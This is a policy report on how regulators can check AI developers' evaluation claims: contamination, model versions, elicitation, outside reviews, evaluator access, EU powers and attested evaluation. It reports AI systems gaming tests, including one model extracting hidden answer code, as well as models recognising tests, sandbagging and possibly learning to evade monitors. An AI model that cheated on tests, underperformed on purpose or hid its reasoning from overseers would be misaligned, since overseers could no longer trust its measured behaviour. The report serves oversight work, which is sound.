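A re-test cannot detect inflation caused by a model having seen a benchmark's problems during training, because even a perfect re-test would reproduce the inflated score. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified for this reason in February 2026, writing in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was "increasingly contaminated". Epoch now labels it flawed.

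The regulator therefore needs some tests of its own, with questions it has kept private. It also can't count on other testers to have checked the developer's figures. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their data had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of those differences probably come from different test settings, and on small benchmarks 5% can be ordinary noise.

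### When the tested model is not the released model

Developers keep adjusting a model after testing it, so its name alone does not identify the version someone tested. For example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists two versions of V4 Pro, a preview and a general release labelled 0813. A re-test of the general release would check a different version from the preview.

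Testers sometimes deliberately use a different version of a model from the one available to the public. For its July report, CAISI measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The publicly available versions have those safeguards on. A customer who repeated the hacking tests might get a lower score because the model refused some tasks, but that would not make CAISI's figures wrong.

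The problem remains even when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because people can run them in different ways. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit one, because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit version to users. CAISI checked that the shorter number format had not weakened the model much by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different commercial hosts and found that the host also affected every model's score. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. At one host, the reasoning-effort setting never reached gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so the scores from some hosts understated the model's performance. In a re-test, the regulator should repeat failed requests and report how many there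 were.

The regulator could link a score to a release by asking the developer to record a hash of the model's parameters when it runs its tests and another at release. Matching hashes would show that the parameters had not changed, if the regulator could trust the developer to compute them from the right files. Anyone can compute the release hash of an open model from the published files, but checking either hash of a closed model would require access that outside testers rarely have.

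The regulator can also run the same questions on both the tested and the released versions of the model. Sixteen runs of each on GPQA Diamond would reveal a difference of about 2 points at 85% accuracy. Equal scores would not prove the versions were identical, because later training could change one ability without affecting scientific knowledge. The regulator should repeat the tests that matter for its decision, and should do so again if the developer adds a filter or changes how the model refuses requests, even if the parameters are the same.

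## Checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Any customer can re-run GPQA Diamond, but the results that decide a developer's safety duties are much harder to repeat. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its open model gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. An outsider who wanted to check this would first need the tests. Developers often keep such tests secret so that future models can't train on the answers, and some tests contain information that would help someone build a weapon. Repeating a "human uplift" study, which measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task, also requires recruiting new participants.

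The claim is also negative, which makes it harder to confirm. One success shows that a model can do a task, but failures only put an upper limit on how often it is likely to succeed in that set-up. If a model fails in ten independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 26%. After 100 failures, the limit falls to about 3%. But a criminal who had a 3% chance each time and could try 100 times would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures also assume that the tester used the model as well as the criminal would.

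### The assumptions behind a negative result

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They list the ways a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Then they try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it can't, they infer that it lacks the dangerous capability. This inference depends on three assumptions, and an outsider can test each of them only in part.

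| Assumption | How it can fail | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage: the developer considered every relevant route to harm | Someone, or the model itself, finds another route | Point out a missing route, but not prove that none is missing |
| Proxy validity: a model that fails the proxy would also fail the dangerous task | The model reaches the harmful result without the skill that the proxy measures | Look for people or models that fail the proxy but manage something harder |
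| Adequate elicitation: the developer brought out the model's full ability | Better prompts, tools or further training would raise the score | Try to get a higher score |

Elicitation is the easiest of the three to challenge, because an outsider who gets a much higher score shows that the developer didn't elicit the model's full capability. If the outsider also gets a low score, both may have missed the same technique.

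Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the risk is people misusing the model. The tester only has to do better than a criminal would at drawing out the model's abilities, and can have advantages a criminal lacks, such as a model with its safeguards off and permission to train it further. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation for a model that might cause harm on its own, because the tester would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and nobody knows where that limit is.

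They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and stop development where the justifications are inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, so the requirement to stop could halt a lot of work. A regulator could adopt the disclosure rule without that requirement and would then have specific statements to check, such as "we assume that a model which cannot correct a laboratory protocol cannot guide a novice through one".

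### Low ability or weak elicitation

A raw score can be very misleading. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on its gpt-oss tests, reports that the released model scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer. Anyone can train an open model to stop refusing, so the score was almost no evidence of what the model knew. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to remove its refusals and improve its biology and hacking skills. The company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the High level.

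Before the release, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method without re-running any experiments. It read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from the same procedure applied to an earlier model, o4-mini. It then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and to say which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing, which helps separate the two causes.

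Another urgent recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests, so a finding that a similar model was below High could depend heavily on ProtocolQA. An early version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and re-ran every model. The correction was justified, but it also made a negative finding easier to reach, so an outsider should see changes like this.

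OpenAI said it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's tally adds up to eight, and it lists one urgent recommendation, clear criteria for what counts as High, as only partly addressed. The review was also narrow by design. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR was not asked whether a better-funded attacker could get further.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

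An independent tester that runs its own tests may still be unable to produce a single number. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered both the final model and a version with safeguards off. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

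Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
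|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The three estimates differ more than twentyfold, though they come from the same set of attempts. If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would have been under it by the first method and over it by the other two. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

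None of the methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for using shortcuts that may not exist in real work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The best choice may also depend on the danger being assessed. Finding a hidden answer file is little evidence of whether a model can do research, but it is closer to the skills a hacker needs.

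METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. That judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker than a measurement because the scores came from the company being assessed and because a regulator wants a test partly to find out whether a model has departed from the trend.

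By contrast, METR could give a single estimate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement. A regulator that receives a time horizon should ask for the result under all three scoring rules and for the transcripts of the disputed attempts. If the results differ widely, the tester could fix the exploited tasks and run them again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

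### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in real use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reports that, during one experimental training run, the rate at which the model said in its written reasoning that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

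These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues tried to find an upper bound by asking 12 models directly. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model to judge which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial developer's family the newest model did best. The result is an upper bound only if the question itself does not prompt suspicion and the models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues could not test whether the models were honest.

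Evaluation awareness limits what a regulator can learn from a re-test. If a model behaves more cautiously whenever it recognises a safety test, the developer and the regulator can run the same test and both get a reassuring score. The matching scores would show that the developer reported its result accurately, but not how the model behaves with real users. Repeating the test 16 times would only measure the misleading score more precisely. In a capability test, the score may be too low because the model deliberately underperforms, or too high because it uses its knowledge of the test to cheat.

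Researchers disagree about how much this happens in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises two experiments. In one, open reasoning models' benchmark behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. In the other, saying so made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in the Apollo and OpenAI work, suppressing a model's reasoning about the test increased its covert behaviour, and introducing such reasoning reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

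Because these results are mixed, a regulator cannot apply a standard correction to every score. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of awareness beside each safety result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

Testers can also make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. On ordinary coding tasks, the simulation was hard to tell from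 real use. When shown one transcript of each, the best model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real use did.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some attempts, but people who checked a sample found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. Both models also often refused to take part in the research, and a refusal gives the tester no evidence of what the model would have done if it had taken part. Souly and colleagues call the result for Opus 4.5 "initial evidence", partly because a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

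Sometimes a tester should decline to give a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. A regulator should record such a test as inconclusive, not as a pass.

METR found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and took some comfort that OpenAI had detected and reported this. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer such problems, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

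### How far outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic

Two reviews of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 are unusually detailed. In both, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion but found significant weaknesses in the case for it.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report called the risk that the model would take harmful actions of its own accord very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* identifies some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which METR took as a sign that there might be more. The review also finds little evidence that puts an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had not used strong elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, to test how well the model could hide its reasoning.

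One test measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had described the model's score as roughly the best it could do, but METR expected further training to raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the skill, but slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

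The second review covered Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems:

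- The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the result would have looked the same.
- Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the others, so the process could correct errors in only one direction.
- Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five never answered the question directly.
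- The survey's opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

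METR agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. In the first review, too, public use made METR more confident. A regulator deciding before release would not have evidence from public use, so it should hold the developer's own case to a higher standard than METR needed to.

### What a regulator can check without a re-run

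Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide is mainly about exaggerated abilities, but the questions work equally well for claims that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic's claim covered research in any field, while its survey asked about one junior job at an AI company. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to make that argument explicitly.

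The regulator can then ask for the records behind the test.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | Refusals, broken tools, early stopping, cheating and remarks about being in a test |
| Elicitation log | Every prompt, tool and fine-tuning method the developer tried, with the scores |
| Scores at several token budgets | Whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out |
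| Test protocol and threshold | Whether the developer fixed them before seeing the results |
| Human baseline | Who the experts were, how long they had and what tools they could use |
| Staff surveys | The full wording and each person's first answer |

Transcripts are probably the best place to start, and the regulator does not have to read them all. If 5% of a model's failures came from refusals or broken tools, reading 60 randomly chosen failures would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. The regulator should itself choose the sample from a complete log.

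Plotting a model's score against its token budget is a quick check on elicitation. If a model solves 10% of tasks with a small budget, 20% with ten times as much and 30% with a hundred times as much, its score at the largest budget is not its limit. METR asked OpenAI for these plots for gpt-oss in both biology and hacking, and OpenAI published them for one evaluation.

The threshold can matter as much as the score. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological and chemical capability in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. A developer that wants to keep its thresholds secret could file them with the regulator before testing. The regulator could then check that they had not changed and judge whether the human baseline was a fair comparison.

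These records would have exposed most of the weaknesses METR found, but a developer could still leave out a damaging run or edit a log. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level.

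## The access and independence an outside tester needs

Outside testers can't find out whether a developer left out a bad result, or how hard it tried to get a good one, without access to material that customers never see. Developers have reasons to guard that material and have usually decided which outsiders can see it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access on its own terms, but most outside testing still depends on the developer's consent.

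### What each level of access can check

The table runs from the least access to the most. Weights are the same thing as the model's parameters.

| Access | What a tester can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A benchmark score for the released model | Refusals hide an ability |
| Early versions and a safeguards-off model | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | The model underperforms on purpose |
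| Reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote about cheating, failing on purpose or being in a test | The model doesn't write down what matters |
| Weights, or permission to train the model further | Whether more training raises the score, and whether the tested and released files match | The developer ran other tests and kept the results to itself |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer followed its own test plan and reported everything | Staff conceal something, or the records omit it |

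A tester with access only to the public version of a model could easily mistake the effect of its safeguards for a lack of ability. Suppose a model completes 5% of the tasks with its safeguards on and 40% with them off. The tester would measure 5%, as an ordinary customer would, but a criminal who found a way round the refusals would get closer to 40%. OpenAI has let outside testers in hacking and biosafety try its models both with and without safeguards.

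OpenAI also gave several testers its models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works out an answer. OpenAI said the traces helped testers spot sandbagging that might not be visible anywhere else. If a trace contains a plan to fail, the low score is no evidence that the model lacks the ability, but finding no such plan is weaker evidence that the model tried.

Early versions also help address the gap between the model someone tested and the one the developer released. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said outside testers of o3 had received early saved copies as well as the final launch candidates. A tester with both can see whether late training changed the results.

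Testers with access to the weights can train the model further, which is the best available check on a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer can let them do this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, but they would then have to trust the developer about which weight files the interface is using.

Outside testers can't check some claims by questioning the model. METR (2026) had non-public documents from Anthropic when it found weaknesses in the company's staff survey on automated research. A tester with the model's weights but not these documents would have missed those weaknesses.

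### What a compute auditor needs

To check a declared compute figure, an auditor needs a list of the chips, their invoices or delivery records, and the cluster's job logs. None of these contains the model or its training data, so a leak would be less dangerous than a leak of the weights, which would let others run the model without its safeguards. A stolen invoice, for example, would reveal how much the developer spent and when.

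Developers see a risk in disclosing compute records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival that knew how many chip-hours a model took to train could work out how efficient the developer's training is.

The architecture-based estimate is even harder to make, because it requires the number of active parameters. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team nearly the same access as its own employees, but withheld the model architecture. The team may therefore be unable to calculate 6 × parameters × tokens. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that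 it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

A regulator could check a developer's reported training compute through a "clean team", which sees confidential information that the rest of the organisation never does. Brundage and colleagues borrow this arrangement from company mergers. One auditor could read the parameter and token counts on the developer's premises, multiply them and report only the product. The regulator would then compare that figure with its own estimate from the chip records.

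Ruling out undeclared training runs requires much more access, because the auditor has to account for everything the company's chips did, including research projects the developer may consider its most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues expect this to be technically difficult, and say that less intensive audits will probably have to trust the developer's claims about compute use. The argument that compute is the less intrusive number to check is therefore strong for declared runs but fairly weak for hidden ones.

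### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model for either of two reasons, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is not enough. It can also investigate EU-wide risks from a model legally classed as posing systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing and safeguards.

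A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is just under the threshold, so its model is not in the systemic-risk category. The AI Office could not evaluate the model on the second ground unless the Commission first designated it. Otherwise, the Office would have to request documents, find them insufficient, and then evaluate the model to check compliance.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how an evaluation would work. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline, and the developer can face a fine for refusing. The access can cover:

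- the model through a programming interface, or internally
- source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running
- anything the developer's own employees can reach

This goes further than nearly any voluntary arrangement. The developer must also make sure that technical limits do not hinder testing, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Slow access could ruin a re-test. Running 500 coding problems 16 times each means 8,000 attempts. If each took half an hour, the re-test would take almost 17 days if the developer allowed ten attempts at once, but less than two days if it allowed 100.

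The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the tests, to the extent needed to keep the tests confidential and sound. Otherwise the developer could read the questions in its logs and train its next model on them. But without logs, the developer has no record to use in disputing a result, so the Commission should keep complete transcripts.

The list mostly covers the model and the machines that host it. It omits training logs, invoices and chip inventories. Employee-level access might well include the logs, but the Commission would more naturally request compute records as documents, using its separate power to demand information.

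If the Commission wants outside experts to do the testing, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts they have had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically ban experts with such ties. A ban would have excluded most of the people who know how to do this work, because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Transluce all made agreements with a leading developer in 2026. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

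The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary procurement, or directly from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members and has already met, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the questions concerned security and independent outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, an Article 92 evaluation is a possible next step. No such evaluation was publicly known by early December, though Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce one.

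### What developers have agreed to voluntarily

Government institutes were the first to get this access. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart as voluntary. The institutes are publicly funded, so they rely on developers for cooperation but not for money.

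Private testers have sometimes seen more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces. The assessment covered a single month. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control over the rest. METR also stated that, except where noted, it had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, which is a valuable assurance for readers who can't see what is missing.

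In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept "embedded" evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these evaluators as qualified outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator that month. Anthropic gave METR access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four testers in November. The table compares some of the terms.

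| Developer and tester | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | METR decides, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of one risk report | Limited to that investigation | Anthropic must approve |
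| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Selected models, saved copies, training data and researchers, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and researchers, for six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

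OpenAI's other two agreements are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that the testers get far less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. They have no access to the company's internal chat and can talk to only some of the staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made in a White House accord in late September.

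The criticism of OpenAI seems fair, but a narrow assignment can still give a tester deep access. METR sets its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run and can examine saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from it, which is more than most testers have ever had. For a regulator checking reported numbers, the bigger gap is that none of OpenAI's four assignments concerns training compute.

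### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that a group of evaluators had opposed such ties in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

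Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A tester can avoid this pressure by refusing payment from developers, but if its access depends on a developer's goodwill, it can still lose that access after a harsh report. Losing access to one developer is serious because there are only a handful of leading ones.

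Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The AI Office wants some influence over the choice, at least for models that pose systemic risk. At a workshop in July, it proposed scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A workshop in January 2027 will focus on embedded evaluators, including how long they should stay and when a developer may redact or delay their findings.

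What evaluators may publish has caused the most disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Within days, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Its agreement with METR allows METR to object publicly to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

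Embedded staff could carry a developer's secrets to a rival, and Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work. But the same fact, such as how a model was trained, can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

Under the terms for its work, Apollo can't publish something it heard from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable, since it protects OpenAI from stray remarks that turn out to be wrong, but it can limit what the public learns. An employee's tip about a missing test result may never be published, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

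Employees also have to feel able to talk to outside testers. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, other employees may become more careful about what they say to evaluators. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, and a regulator reading an outside report should ask whether the tester held any.

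It should also ask for the unredacted version, a list of the access the developer refused, and the contract.

### Levels of assurance and who might require them

The phrase "independently tested" can describe any outside assessment, from a few weeks of queries to years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make these differences clear. The table applies the levels to reported training compute and self-reported evaluation results.

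| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Could it catch selective reporting of test results? | Could it catch an undeclared training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Not reliably | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Yes, in the areas the auditor samples | No |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Yes | Major ones, with full compute accounting |
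| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes | Even fairly small ones |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose guesses. Renting chips for a training run at the EU threshold might cost $14 million, and an AAL-1 audit would cost about 2 to 4% of that. A large developer can afford such an audit, but a small one would find it much harder.

At AAL-1, the auditor uses the model through an interface, with the safety filters on or off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level.

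At AAL-2, the auditor starts to check the developer's numbers properly. It re-runs a sample of the internal evaluations and sees records of how the company allocated its compute. It also builds a statistical fingerprint of the model it tested, to confirm that customers are getting the same one. The proposal makes AAL-2 the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As described, METR's access at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2.

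An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision and must be paid by someone other than the developer. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and physical tests of sample chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. The dates look optimistic because much of the necessary hardware is still at the research stage.

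They also suggest that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and say in its report that it could not support the claim. This needs no new technology, and a regulator could apply the same rule to a missing elicitation log or invoice.

In the United States, the White House accord commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary and reports that without uniform rules evaluators face a lopsided balance of power. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by licensing outside organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed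 to grade their own homework*, support the bill partly because it would create a market for independent verification. They argue that the public now learns of failures only when companies choose to disclose them.

Licensing would give a regulator some power over bad auditors, because it could revoke their licences. But if developers could choose among licensed firms, they would have an incentive to pick the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose countering this with standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and an oversight body that audits the auditors. Judging a safety framework is also different from confirming a compute figure or a test score, and an auditor could do it well without re-running any evaluations.

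### Proving a score without showing the model

Much of the conflict over access arises because the developer does not want to hand over its weights and the tester does not want to hand over its questions. An attested evaluation would let them run the test together while keeping both the weights and the questions secret.

The more practical version uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It works roughly like this:

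1. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the tester loads the encrypted questions and the harness.
2. The enclave computes a hash of each.
3. It runs the test and releases the score, but neither the weights nor the questions.
4. The chip signs the score and the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
5. The regulator checks the signature, then compares the hash of the weights with the hash of the released model.

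The regulator would then no longer have to trust the developer to hash the right files when it tests a closed model.

The other version uses a cryptographic proof instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and generates a proof that those weights produced particular answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so this method is poorly suited to large models and especially to agentic tests, where one attempt can involve hours of work.

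Enclaves avoid most of that extra computation because the chip simply runs the model. The expense is in the engineering, and there is little experience to draw on. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected evaluations using Nvidia H100 enclaves and software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues expect audits that combine continuous access with specialised technical verification to cost several million dollars a year. Enclaves also depend on the chip itself being trustworthy.

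Even a perfect enclave would prove only that certain weights, questions and software produced a certain score. The developer could have run the test 20 times and submitted only the result it preferred. Numbering every run inside the enclave would help, provided the developer had no other copy of the test. The model may also have seen similar questions in training, or recognised that it was being tested. And the regulator can't use the hash of the tested weights to check that customers are served the same weights unless it can also get a trustworthy hash from the servers those customers use.

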